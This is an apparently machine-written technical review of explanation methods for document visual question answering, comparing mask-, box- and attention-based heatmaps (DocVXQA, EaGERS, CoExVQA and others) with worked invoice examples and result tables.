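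Ellinson and colleagues explain how a sparsity penalty can encourage such codes. In their example, a café's profit depends on the temperature, because different drinks sell in warm and cold weather. The selector can show fewer features by hiding the temperature on warm days, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm. The explanation for a warm day then omits the temperature, even though profit always depends on it. In a document, a mask could similarly hide a tick box whenever it is ticked.

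This seems unlikely for most questions in DocVQA. A code for "1,380.00" would need its own pattern for every possible amount, and both the smoothness penalty and the prior restrict the patterns available. The risk is greater for yes-or-no questions, which would need only two patterns.

One known remedy, from Ellinson and colleagues, is to fill the hidden parts with random values from the data, so that the predictor can't easily detect what is missing. On an invoice, this would scatter pieces of other invoices over the page, including other totals, which might be worse than the original problem. The approach of Jethani and colleagues suits documents better. They judge a selection with a separate predictor trained to work with any subset of the input. A simple version for DocVXQA would be to pass its masked pages to a model that had never trained with the mask head. If that model answered about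 as well, a private code would be an unlikely explanation for DocVXQA's accuracy.

### EaGERS, masking without training

*Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) describes EaGERS, a pipeline that also has a model answer from a masked page but involves no training. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters.

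Qwen first receives the page and the question and writes a short rationale that describes how to find the answer but is not meant to state it. EaGERS then divides the page into a grid of 25 or 50 cells. Three models that place text and images in a shared space (BLIP, CLIP and ALIGN) each compare the rationale with every cell by cosine similarity. Each model selects the 30% of cells most similar to the rationale, and a majority vote determines which cells stay visible, with average similarity as the tie-breaker. EaGERS paints the other cells black and gives Qwen the masked page and the question without the rationale, so the rationale can influence the answer only through the choice of cells.

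Hormazábal and colleagues tested both grids on the DocVQA validation questions, with and without a 15% margin around the selected cells:

| Setting | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cells | 0.642 | 0.753 |
| 50 cells | 0.667 | 0.779 |
| 25 cells, with margin | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| 50 cells, with margin | 0.745 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, full page | 0.712 | 0.829 |

Even without the margin, the masked pages in EaGERS preserved at least 90% of the full-page accuracy, compared with three quarters for DocVXQA. The comparison somewhat favors EaGERS, whose answering model is about ten times as large. The best of EaGERS's four settings slightly beat the full page, by 3.3 points of accuracy but only 0.004 of ANLS. Hormazábal and colleagues suggest this may be because a narrower view removes distractions. EaGERS also takes longer, about 17 seconds per question instead of 7.

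Even the finer grid has large cells, measuring 42 by 30 mm on an A4 page, so all three lines at the foot of our invoice could easily fit in one. The margin improves the scores because answers often cross the border between cells, but it also uncovers more of the page. If it makes each selected cell 15% wider and taller, the area of an isolated cell grows by about a third.

A random third of the page would contain the answer only about a third of the time, so the selection is clearly better than chance. It is less clear that the selection depends on the question, because cells full of print are more likely to contain an answer than empty ones, and the test has no control that keeps only the fullest cells.

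EaGERS avoids one of DocVXQA's weaknesses, because Qwen never trained with the masks and can't have learned a code. However, the relevance in its map comes even less from the answering model itself. Qwen supplies only a written rationale, which BLIP, CLIP and ALIGN turn into a map without access to Qwen's internals. The rationale may also misdescribe how Qwen would have answered from the full page, and Hormazábal and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes refers to the wrong area.

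Some of the rationale probably has little effect, too. If Qwen writes that the total is "in the bottom right corner, next to the words Total due", the location should help very little, because the three models compare the text with each cell's image separately, and a cropped cell shows its contents but not its position on the page. Running the pipeline with a rationale for a different question about the same page would show how much the selection depends on the rationale.

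## CoExVQA, a model that predicts a heatmap, a box and an answer

CoExVQA, which Indrehus and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces DocVXQA's single, ambiguous mask with a heatmap of what is relevant to the question and a box around the answer. The model then reads the answer using only the part of the page inside the box, so the box constrains the answer. The heatmap is only one influence on where the box goes, and the paper's evidence that the model relies on the heatmap is weaker than it looks.

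### From page to answer

CoExVQA uses the same base version of Pix2Struct as DocVXQA and adds 48 million parameters to Pix2Struct's 282 million. The encoder processes the page, with the question drawn above it, and produces an embedding for each of 512 patches. A small network called the question projector takes these embeddings and, separately, the question's tokens, and gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. These scores form the heatmap $\hat H_Q$.

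The heatmap then adjusts the embeddings through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Two small networks, $g_\gamma$ and $g_\beta$, turn a patch's score into a scaling and a shift for each of the 768 numbers in its embedding. With $E$ for the original embeddings and $\odot$ for number-by-number multiplication, the adjusted embeddings are

$$\tilde E=E\odot(1+\gamma)+\beta,\qquad \gamma=g_\gamma(\hat H_Q),\quad \beta=g_\beta(\hat H_Q)$$

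Suppose one number in the embedding of the patch over "Total due" is 2.0. If the patch scores 0.9 and the networks return $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the number becomes 2.0 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 3.1. If the patch scores 0 and they return $\gamma=-0.2$ and $\beta=0$, it becomes 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6. A score of 0 therefore changes an embedding without erasing it, whereas DocVXQA removes a patch that scores 0.

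A second network, the answer projector, takes the adjusted embeddings and the question and predicts the centre, width and height of a box. CoExVQA cuts this box out of the original page image, enlarges it to full size, and runs the crop and the question through the encoder again. The decoder writes the answer from this second encoding. On our invoice, a good heatmap would be brightest around the "Total due" line, the box would enclose "1,380.00", and the decoder would copy the number from the enlarged crop. The second encoding roughly doubles the running time.

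Indrehus and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the page at its original size and blanks out everything outside the box.

### The training targets

Like DocVXQA, CoExVQA is trained to produce a heatmap that resembles a retriever's map. It uses ColSmol as the retriever. Indrehus and colleagues first removed highlights on blank areas and page borders from ColSmol's maps.

Box prediction also needs a training target, which DocVQA doesn't supply. Indrehus and colleagues ran OCR on each page, found the line of text that best matched the answer, and drew a box around it with a small margin. In about a fifth of the training examples, the answer was only part of the line, so the box also contained other words. If our invoice repeats the total on a payment slip, the search may also pick the wrong copy. The researchers checked 200 of these boxes by hand and found 86% acceptable.

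Three terms compare the predicted box $\hat b$ with its target $b$. With $r$ for the predicted box's area divided by the target's, they are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GIoU}}=1-\mathrm{GIoU}(\hat b,b),\quad \mathcal L_{\text{centre}}=\lVert\hat c-c\rVert,\quad \mathcal L_{\text{area}}=(\sqrt r-1)^2$$

Plain IoU is 0 for every box that misses, so a near miss scores the same as a distant one. Generalised IoU (GIoU) takes the smallest rectangle around both boxes and subtracts from the IoU the share of that rectangle that neither box covers. Suppose both boxes measure 20 by 5 mm and lie side by side. If they touch, the GIoU is 0 and the loss is 1. With a 20 mm gap between them, a third of the surrounding rectangle is empty and the loss is 1.33, so training can move the boxes closer together. The centre term adds the distance between the two centres $\hat c$ and $c$. The area term compares the sizes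 of the boxes. A box with four times the right area has an area loss of (2 − 1)² = 1.

The complete loss adds the usual cross-entropy of the answer:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{\text{prior}}\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat H_Q,H_Q)+\mathcal L_{\text{box}}+\lambda_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)$$

Here $H_Q$ is ColSmol's map and $\mathcal L_{\text{box}}$ is the weighted sum of the box terms. Early boxes often miss the answer, so the weight $\lambda_{\text{dec}}$ starts at 0 and rises over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Otherwise the decoder would learn to answer from the wrong crops.

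### Which step the design enforces

If the box encloses only "1,150.00", the decoder can't read "1,380.00", because that number isn't in its input. An answer that doesn't appear in the box therefore means that the model misread the crop or produced the answer without reading it.

The second possibility is real, because a model given only a crop can still answer from memorised training data. Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, tested Pix2Struct and Donut on 4,654 questions they had used to train them, with the answers erased from the pages. Pix2Struct still correctly answered about 94 questions that a copy trained without them could not. It got 21 right even when they paired the question with an unrelated page. With Donut, the number of memorised answers rose from 63 at the highest training resolution to 756 at the lowest,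 presumably because training pushes a model to memorise answers it can't read.

CoExVQA's training could encourage the same habit. When a training crop misses the answer, the loss still rewards the decoder for producing it. Memorised answers to single training questions won't help on new pages, but common answers may. In Pinto and colleagues' comparison, models that had not seen the questions could still supply frequent names of organisations. The same paper tested a remedy that would suit CoExVQA well, which was to add copies of the training pages with the answer erased and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct output. The base version of Pix2Struct then gave no memorised answers, and its ANLS on new questions rose by 0.034. In CoExVQA, such training might let the decoder indicate when a box has missed the answer.

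The step from heatmap to box has no comparable constraint. FiLM leaves the content of every patch available, and the encoder has already combined the page with the question. The answer projector also receives the question directly. It could therefore find the total without using the heatmap. Indrehus and colleagues accept that FiLM "does not enforce a strict information bottleneck", but argue that the trained model depends on the heatmap anyway, which needs to be tested by experiment.

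The enforced box also doesn't explain why the model chose one number over another. If the box fits tightly around "1,380.00", the model rejected the subtotal when it placed the box, before the decoder read anything. DocVXQA has the same problem with its masking pass. A looser box leaves part of the choice to the decoder. If the crop contains all three lines at the foot of the invoice, the decoder has to tell the amounts apart, and the crop shows the labels it could use to do so.

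### Better on invoices, worse on DocVQA

The crop variant performs better than DocVXQA on invoices but worse on DocVQA. The table gives averages over all questions, and its area ratio is the $r$ in the area loss.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ANLS | Coverage | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFL-DocVQA | Pix2Struct, full page | 0.80 | 0.92 | – | – |
| PFL-DocVQA | DocVXQA | 0.43 | 0.66 | – | – |
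| PFL-DocVQA | CoExVQA, blanked page | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 2.9 |
| PFL-DocVQA | CoExVQA, crop | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 4.9 |
| DocVQA | Pix2Struct, full page | – | 0.77 | – | – |
| DocVQA | DocVXQA | 0.38 | 0.54 | – | – |
| DocVQA | CoExVQA, blanked page | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| DocVQA | CoExVQA, crop | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 19.5 |

On DocVQA, CoExVQA reads from boxes that cover under 3% of the page, while DocVXQA's masks leave 23% visible. It also uses half as many patches. CoExVQA loses accuracy but gives a far more compact explanation, although most of its boxes are in the wrong place.

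CoExVQA's main problem is finding the answer region rather than reading it. Indrehus and colleagues got an ANLS of 0.87 from enlarged crops of the true answer region, about twice the 0.43 that the model gets with its own boxes. The crops already identify which text is the answer, so the 0.87 doesn't measure question answering, but it does show that the decoder can usually read a well-placed crop.

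The cause of this difficulty is less clear. Larger answer projectors didn't consistently help. Retraining with 300 hand-drawn boxes, 200 of them for training, raised ANLS from 0.43 to 0.48. Indrehus and colleagues consider this gain marginal and take it as a sign that noisy targets aren't the main obstacle. But the gain is surprisingly large for so few boxes, given that the training set has about 37,000, so it may partly reflect variation between runs.

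Resolution is a more likely cause. Pix2Struct represents each patch by 16 by 16 pixels. With 512 patches, each pixel covers about 0.7 mm of an A4 page, so a digit 2.5 mm high is less than four pixels tall. The model has to place the box from this low-resolution view. Another test by Indrehus and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave the decoder the target location but made it answer from the first encoding of the page, without a crop, and ANLS never rose above 0.38.

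A blurred view is less of a handicap on invoices, where the layout alone often indicates where the total is. Indrehus and colleagues attribute the better results on invoices to the size of the dataset, but their own figures suggest that the repetition of suppliers and fields matters more. They also trained a larger Pix2Struct on a random 20% of PFL-DocVQA. The full dataset is about six times as large as DocVQA, so this sample is only slightly larger than DocVQA. Yet coverage was 0.72 on invoices and 0.39 on DocVQA, and ANLS was 0.75 and 0.48. Because suppliers and fields repeat, a well-placed box on an invoice may show only that the model has learned that supplier's layout.

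The size of the box involves a trade-off. These are four of the DocVQA runs with the crop variant. Their other loss weights differ too, so the comparison is only approximate:

| Weight on area loss | Area ratio | Coverage | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 19.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 334 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

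Tight boxes usually miss the target. Without a penalty on area, the boxes average 334 times the size of the target and must often cover a large part of the page, so they explain very little, yet ANLS is still 0.40 with them. On DocVQA, the best model's boxes raise ANLS by only 0.03 over a model that hardly narrows down the page, although they raise accuracy by more.

### What happens when the heatmap goes dark

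Indrehus and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its heatmap by changing the heatmap partway through the calculation. For each DocVQA validation question, they found the patches that were in the top 70% of both the predicted heatmap and ColSmol's map. They set the heatmap to zero on these patches just before the FiLM step. In a second version, they also masked the patches' embeddings. For comparison, they repeated both versions on the patches outside this overlap. Each patch in the chosen area had a 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% chance of being masked.

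Accuracy changed as follows:

| Masked patches | Heatmap only | Heatmap and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Overlap, 10% | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| Overlap, 50% | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Overlap, 90% | 0.289 | 0.257 |
| Overlap, all | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Outside, 10% | 0.334 | 0.340 |
| Outside, 50% | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Outside, 90% | 0.327 | 0.356 |
| Outside, all | 0.323 | 0.357 |

Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the model is faithful to the heatmap and has learned to separate relevant regions from irrelevant ones. The first column supports a limited version of the first claim, that the heatmap has some influence on the box. When the heatmap is dark across the whole overlap, the model answers about 270 fewer of the 4,955 questions correctly, too many to be due to chance. The crop still comes from the untouched page, so the loss must come from boxes that moved.

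But the model keeps 84% of its accuracy with the heatmap darkened over the page's content. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the heatmap were the main guide to the answer. For most of the questions the model can answer, the embeddings and the question are apparently enough to place a usable box.

Even the 16% that is lost may overstate the heatmap's role. A heatmap that is zero across all the main text is probably unfamiliar to the model, because the ColSmol maps used in training are zero mostly on margins and blank areas. The answer projector may do worse because the pattern is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't rely on the details of the usual one. Saifullah and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their own tests. The same caution applies to the masked embeddings.

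### A mask that covers the page's content

The effects in the second column are larger, but they are weak evidence about the heatmap because the overlap is so large. Two sets that each contain 70% of the patches must share at least 40% of the page, and would share about 49% if they were unrelated. Indrehus and colleagues also observe that masking the overlap removes the patches covering the page's main content.

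ColSmol's cleaned map is also close to zero on about 59% of patches, so only about 41% have a noticeable score. Because the selection includes 70% of patches, at least two fifths of the supposedly relevant ones have a retriever score close to zero.

The comparison is therefore largely between removing the embeddings of printed content and removing those of the margins. Only the first hurts performance, as one would expect from any model that reads the page, even one whose heatmap marked the ink regardless of the question.

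Removing the embeddings outside the overlap raises accuracy from 0.335 to 0.357, or about 106 more correct answers. Indrehus and colleagues take this to confirm that the model had identified those patches as uninformative. It could equally mean that the patches were still influencing the answers, since removing them would have made no difference if the heatmap had already excluded them. ColSmol's map also partly determines which patches stay, so masking may have helped the model by hinting at where the retriever found something relevant, which the unmasked model can't see when it answers.

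Accuracy is an indirect measure here too. Answers that the masking corrected are offset by answers that it made wrong, and accuracy doesn't show how far any box moved. Comparing each box before and after masking would be more informative, and would also work for questions that the model gets wrong.

### The graded masking

Indrehus and colleagues argue that their graded masking results rule out information leaking past the heatmap. Accuracy falls sharply and non-linearly as more of the overlap is masked, but hardly changes when the masking is outside the overlap, even at 90%. They conclude that the decoder is "critically dependent on the gated region".

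The grading doesn't resolve the objection, because it changes only how much of an area is removed, not which area is chosen. A model that used only the printed text and ignored the heatmap's ranking would also do worse as more of the text was removed.

The shape of the decline suggests leakage. When a random half of the overlap loses both its heatmap values and its embeddings, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. If the model needed a few particular patches for each question, such as those over "Total due" and "1,380.00", this would often have removed them and lowered accuracy more. The remaining patches probably carry much of the same information because the encoder has mixed it across the page, which would explain why accuracy holds up until nearly all of them are gone.

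The heatmap-only results, which isolate the heatmap's effect, support the description "critically dependent" even less. The drop reaches only 5.4 percentage points when the whole overlap is dark.

### Training without the retriever's map

In a separate experiment, Indrehus and colleagues tested whether the box benefits from a heatmap that looks like a retriever's. They trained only the steps up to the box, with five weights on the imitation of ColSmol. With a weight of 0, the heatmap has no target of its own, and training can shape it only through its effect on the box. Coverage was 14.4% at a weight of 0, 14.3% at 0.2, 15.1% at 0.4, 14.3% at 0.6 and 15.6% at 1.

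These differences are small and irregular, and with only one run per setting they could easily be noise. The full-weight run also started with a different bias for the box's width and height, which may explain part of its lead. When the heatmap was instead applied by simply scaling the embeddings, every run with the retriever's map did worse than the run without it.

So the model finds answers about as well when it isn't trained to make its heatmap resemble relevance to the question. The features that make the heatmap look sensible to a reader come largely from imitating ColSmol, and the box hardly depends on them. This doesn't prove that the finished CoExVQA ignores its heatmap, since a model trained without ColSmol could still use the scores as some other internal signal. A run without the FiLM step would show whether the box depends on a heatmap of any kind.

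### Why correct answers have better boxes

Indrehus and colleagues also sort the validation questions by answer quality. The predicted boxes covered 70% of the target on average where ANLS was at least 0.75, and 13% where it was below 0.5. The boxes were also smaller for the good answers, at 13 times the size of the target compared with 24 times for the poor ones. The researchers argue that this gap shows the explanations are faithful to the decision process.

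A good part of the gap in coverage between correct and wrong answers is built into the design, because the decoder can copy an answer only if the box contains it. Even a model that placed its boxes at random and read whatever was inside would show such a gap. Most of its boxes would miss the target and produce wrong answers, and the few that landed on it would produce correct ones. The gap confirms that the decoder reads from the crop, which was already clear from the architecture, but it is not evidence about the heatmap.

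The target box and the correct answer aren't independent measures either, since OCR found the box by searching for that answer. Both test whether the model was right, not whether its explanation is faithful. If CoExVQA puts its box around the subtotal and answers "1,150.00", coverage is zero, even though the box shows exactly where the wrong answer came from.

Good answers whose boxes miss the target are more revealing, and with an average coverage of 70% there could be quite a few. Some boxes may cut off part of a word that the decoder can still guess. Others may contain a second copy of the answer, or the OCR search may have put the target in the wrong place. In the remaining cases, the decoder would have produced the answer without seeing it. Counting the correct answers with zero coverage and looking at their crops would show how often the decoder does this.

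### Controls that would settle it

A fair masking test would use a much smaller region, because selecting 70% of each map leaves too little print outside the overlap for a comparison. One could mask the top 10% of the heatmap and compare the effect with that of masking the same number of other printed patches on the same page. If masking the top patches affected the answer much more, the heatmap would be identifying something the model relies on beyond the presence of text.

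Xiang, Guan and colleagues (*DocTrace*, 2026) ran a test closer to this on a model that cites numbered blocks of a document, such as paragraphs and tables, as evidence for its answers. Masking the cited blocks changed 82.8% of the answers that had been correct, while masking uncited blocks changed 9.6%. Both sets of blocks consist of document content, so the difference can't come from comparing text with empty margins. They also counted changed answers, which a net change in accuracy can hide.

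Swapping heatmaps would be a more decisive test of CoExVQA. One would ask the model for the total due but insert the heatmap it produced for "Who is the provider of this document?", leaving the embeddings and the question unchanged. Because the model produced that heatmap for the same page, it would be a less unusual input than all zeros. If the box moved to the supplier's name, the heatmap would be controlling where the model places it. If the box stayed on "1,380.00", the heatmap would have little influence on where the model looks for its answer, even if it looked plausible.

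## Where large vision-language models look, and whether they need to

General-purpose vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL answer questions about a page without first producing a mask or a box, so a heatmap must come from their internal weights or from tests that change the page. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) explain that such models are hard to map because their answers can be any length and depend partly on language patterns. Many of the models also combine several vision encoders or resolutions, so an internal position may not correspond to one place on the image.

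There are also far more maps to choose from. A vision encoder turns the page into patch tokens, and a large language model processes them in one sequence with the question and the answer so far. Every attention head in every layer has its own map for every answer token, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers. Averaging all the maps gives a single map, but it mixes heads that locate text with heads that do something else.

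### Finding the words that depend on the page

Asked for the total on the paper supplier's invoice, a large model might write "The total is 1,380.00". It could produce most of that sentence without the page. Xing and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each answer token $a_t$ given the real image $I$ with its probability given a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},I,Q)-\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},\tilde I,Q)$$

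Here $Q$ is the question and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the answer might look like this:

| Token | Probability, sharp page | Probability, blurred page | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| total | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.79 |
| ,380 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 6.09 |
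| .00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 1, the method keeps "1" and ",380" and ignores the rest. In a real example, LLaVA-1.5, an open model, attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, but to Vincent van Gogh when given only the blurred picture. Once "Leon" is in the answer, the remaining pieces of Leonardo's name are about as likely with the blurred picture as with the sharp one, so they are little help in finding where the model looked.

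The method skips the first token because that token often decides the structure of the sentence. This rule suits full sentences better than the short answers common in document datasets. If the model writes only "1,380.00", the rule discards the "1", and a one-token answer such as "Yes" leaves nothing to map. Blurring is also a less neutral baseline for documents than for photographs. A blurred invoice still shows its coloured band and the shape of its table. A model that recognises the supplier from this layout could therefore score a low ratio on the supplier's name even though it used the image.

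### Fitting a mask to the answer

The selected tokens give a single score $f$, the sum of their log probabilities. Xing and colleagues then search for the mask that affects this score most. The mask $M$ is 1 where the image stays sharp and 0 where the blurred copy replaces it:

$$\Phi(M)=I\odot M+\tilde I\odot(1-M)$$

$$\min_M\ f(\Phi(M))-f(\Phi(1-M))+g(M)$$

The first term is a deletion test, which rewards the mask if blurring a region makes the answer unlikely. The second is an insertion test, which rewards it if the answer is likely when only that region is sharp. The penalty $g$ keeps the region small and smooth. It also includes a term that makes the early steps of the search easier and fades as the search goes on. The heatmap shows the region that the mask blurs.

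In the invoice example, $f$ is −0.2 on the sharp page and −8.1 on the blurred one. Suppose the "Total due" line covers 2% of the page, and $f$ is −7 when only that line is blurred and −1 when only that line is sharp. If the penalty is ten times the share of the page blurred, the objective for this line is −7 + 1 + 0.2 = −5.8. For an equally large piece of blank margin it is −0.2 + 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.1, and for the whole page it is −8.1 + 0.2 + 10 = 2.1. The search would select the "Total due" line because it has the lowest objective of the three.

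This approach tests whether image regions are both necessary and sufficient for the model's own answer. It also handles an amount printed twice, where covering one copy may have no effect. The deletion term improves only when the mask blurs both copies, so the map would tend to colour both, but it would do so even if the model had used only one.

### Results on photographs and other pictures

Xing and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. LLaVA-OneVision processes images at several resolutions, and Cambrian combines four vision encoders. None of the benchmarks consists of document pages. They first blurred each image and measured how much less likely the answer became. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions, the answer lost less than 30% of its probability in 25.3% of cases for LLaVA-1.5, 16.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and 3.3% for Cambrian.

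These percentages may partly reflect the length of the answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each of 20 tokens became 5% less likely, the whole answer would become 64% less likely. A model that gives longer answers could therefore appear more dependent on the image.

The heatmaps cover only questions on which all three models clearly depended on the image, 34–47% of those in the three main benchmarks. The table shows results on MMStar, which retained the largest share of its questions. Deletion measures how much of the score remains as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better. Insertion measures how fast the score recovers as they are restored, so higher is better. T-MM and IIA, earlier methods for transformers, don't work with Cambrian's mixture of encoders.

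| Map | LLaVA-1.5: deletion | Insertion | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | Insertion | Cambrian: deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.689 | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.550 | 0.391 | 0.656 |
| T-MM | 0.869 | 0.283 | 0.575 | 0.620 | – | – |
| IIA | 0.333 | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.578 | – | – |
| Optimised mask | 0.292 | 0.953 | 0.317 | 0.870 | 0.334 | 0.860 |

The optimised mask scores best throughout, but this is expected because the search directly optimises deletion and insertion. A test that hides pixels in a different way would be more convincing, since the way pixels are hidden affects the scores. On MMVP, the insertion score for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.811 to 0.696 with random noise as the baseline and to 0.644 with a blank image.

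Selecting tokens helped only modestly. Using the probability of the whole answer instead lowered insertion on MMStar from 0.953 to 0.906 but slightly improved deletion. Each map took 7.4 seconds on average. Separate masks for deletion and insertion scored slightly better but took 19.1 seconds.

The models' maps agreed very poorly with people's attention. In the human-attention dataset VQA-HAT, volunteers uncovered the parts of a blurred photograph they needed to answer a question. The IoU between their regions and the models' was about 0.01, and the rank correlation was about −0.2. Very small masks could explain the low IoU. Random disagreement would give a correlation near zero, so the negative value means that the models' maps tended to rank people's regions below the rest of the picture. Xing and colleagues don't explain this, but they point out that a model's focus needn't match a person's.

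They also conclude that the language model's size has little effect on where a model looks, while the vision encoder matters more. Their significance tests gave p = 0.121 for size and p = 0.0008 for the vision architecture. A p-value of 0.121 doesn't establish that size has no effect, and similar deletion scores don't establish that two models use the same regions. The side-by-side maps look alike across sizes, but they are selected examples.

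### Image tokens that attract attention regardless of the question

Attention maps take much less computation than optimised masks, but in large models they tend to highlight irrelevant parts of the image. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens, called attention sinks, receive high attention whatever word the model is processing. In the maps for one photograph, the same irrelevant spots are bright for both "knife" and "cup". Most attention sinks lie on the background, as do the register-like patches in ColPali.

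Kang and colleagues identify sinks by extreme values at a few fixed positions in a token's internal vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are positions 1415 and 2533, which are also extreme in the marker that begins every text. A token counts as a sink if its value at either position is at least 20 times the vector's root mean square, a kind of average size. For example, if the root mean square is 1.5 and the value at position 1415 is 45, the ratio is 30 and the token is a sink.

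Blocking the text tokens from attending to the sinks barely changed performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens' internal vectors than other image tokens did. An image region can therefore appear bright on an attention map but contribute almost nothing to the answer.

Where a model attends can still affect its accuracy. Kang and colleagues found that some heads attend mostly to relevant parts of the image. Moving some of the sinks' attention to other image tokens in those heads improved accuracy slightly, but doing so in every head reduced all the tested scores to zero. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points across six models, for example from 84.3% to 84.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

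*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) gives stronger evidence that particular heads matter. It identifies heads that find target information in long mixtures of text and images, then switches them off. Across four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it first wrote out its reasoning. Switching off these heads also worsened answers about long documents. This tests the heads' causal role, but it doesn't show which part of a page a given answer came from.

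### Dividing by attention under a neutral instruction

A simple correction for sinks is to ask what the model attends to when it has no particular question. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, record the attention at the point where the answer begins, then record it again for the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They divide the first map by the second, patch by patch:

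$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q)=\frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $q'$ the neutral instruction. These are invented values for the question about the invoice total:

| Patch | Attention, total question | Attention, neutral instruction | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank margin (a sink) | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 1.0 |
| "Total due 1,380.00" | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 4.0 |
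| Supplier's name | 0.0300 | 0.0600 | 0.5 |
| Ruled line | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

The division removes the sink, but it also makes the ruled line brighter than the total, because the line's tiny weight happened to grow from almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues add up relative attention over larger windows, which should limit the effect of isolated patches. Another difficulty is that some questions are about things a general description would mention anyway. For "Who is the provider of this document?", attention to the supplier's name might rise only from 0.06 to 0.09, a ratio of 1.5, even if the model relied entirely on that name.

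They tested the corrected maps on TextVQA by dividing the relative attention inside the box around the correct answer by the average for same-sized boxes elsewhere in the picture. In four models, this ratio was well above 1 in most layers. It was about equally high for right and wrong answers, so the models were often attending to the right place even when they answered incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues blame the errors on small print. When the answer covered less than 0.5% of the picture, LLaVA-1.5 got 39.4% right. When they added an enlarged crop around the true answer, it got 70.0%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model of the time, went from 65.8% to 75.6%. Such a crop also gives away the location, so the gain doesn't prove that the model already knew where to look. A fairer test takes the crop from the model's own attention:

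| Image supplied | LLaVA-1.5: TextVQA | DocVQA | InstructBLIP: TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 47.8 | 16.0 | 33.5 | 9.2 |
| Plus crop from relative attention | 55.2 | 19.6 | 45.4 | 10.0 |
| Plus crop from attention weighted by gradients | 56.1 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 10.8 |

The gains are large on photographs and small on documents. LLaVA-1.5 receives images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a digit 2.5 mm high on an A4 page is less than three pixels tall. At that size the model may have trouble both finding the right line and reading it.

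### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined attention on higher-resolution documents, using questions with human-drawn evidence boxes from DocVQA, SROIE (scanned receipts), InfographicVQA and TextVQA. In each layer of six models, it compared the average attention on patches that overlap the evidence with the average on the other patches. Deeper layers gave the evidence more attention on all four datasets, even for questions that the model answered incorrectly.

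They also measured how well attention separates the evidence from the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random evidence patch scores higher than a random patch from elsewhere, so 50% is a coin toss. The best layers differ by model, so they used 100 TextVQA questions to pick the top tenth of layers for each. These are the results on DocVQA, in percent:

| Model | First half of layers | All layers | Second half | Final layer | Selected layers |
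|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.8 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.5 | 53.2 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 55.6 | 81.9 |

The choice of layer matters. A final-layer map from Gemma 3 4B is barely better than chance, while maps from the model's selected layers reach 78.7%. Someone looking only at the final layer might wrongly conclude that the model had missed the evidence.

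But 86% is less impressive on a document, where a map can score nearly as high just by separating print from blank space. Suppose print covers a third of the patches, and a map ranks all printed patches above all blank ones but is otherwise random. An evidence patch then outranks every blank patch and, on average, half of the other printed ones, so the AUROC is about 83%. If print covers half the page, the figure is 75%. Comparing evidence patches only with other printed patches, or scoring a map made for a different question, would show how much of the score depends on the question.

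The result for wrong answers is also an average, so it doesn't show how often the model attended to the right place when it made an error. Some errors may be misreadings of the correct text. A model that misreads "1,380.00" as "1,330.00", for example, is probably attending to the correct line.

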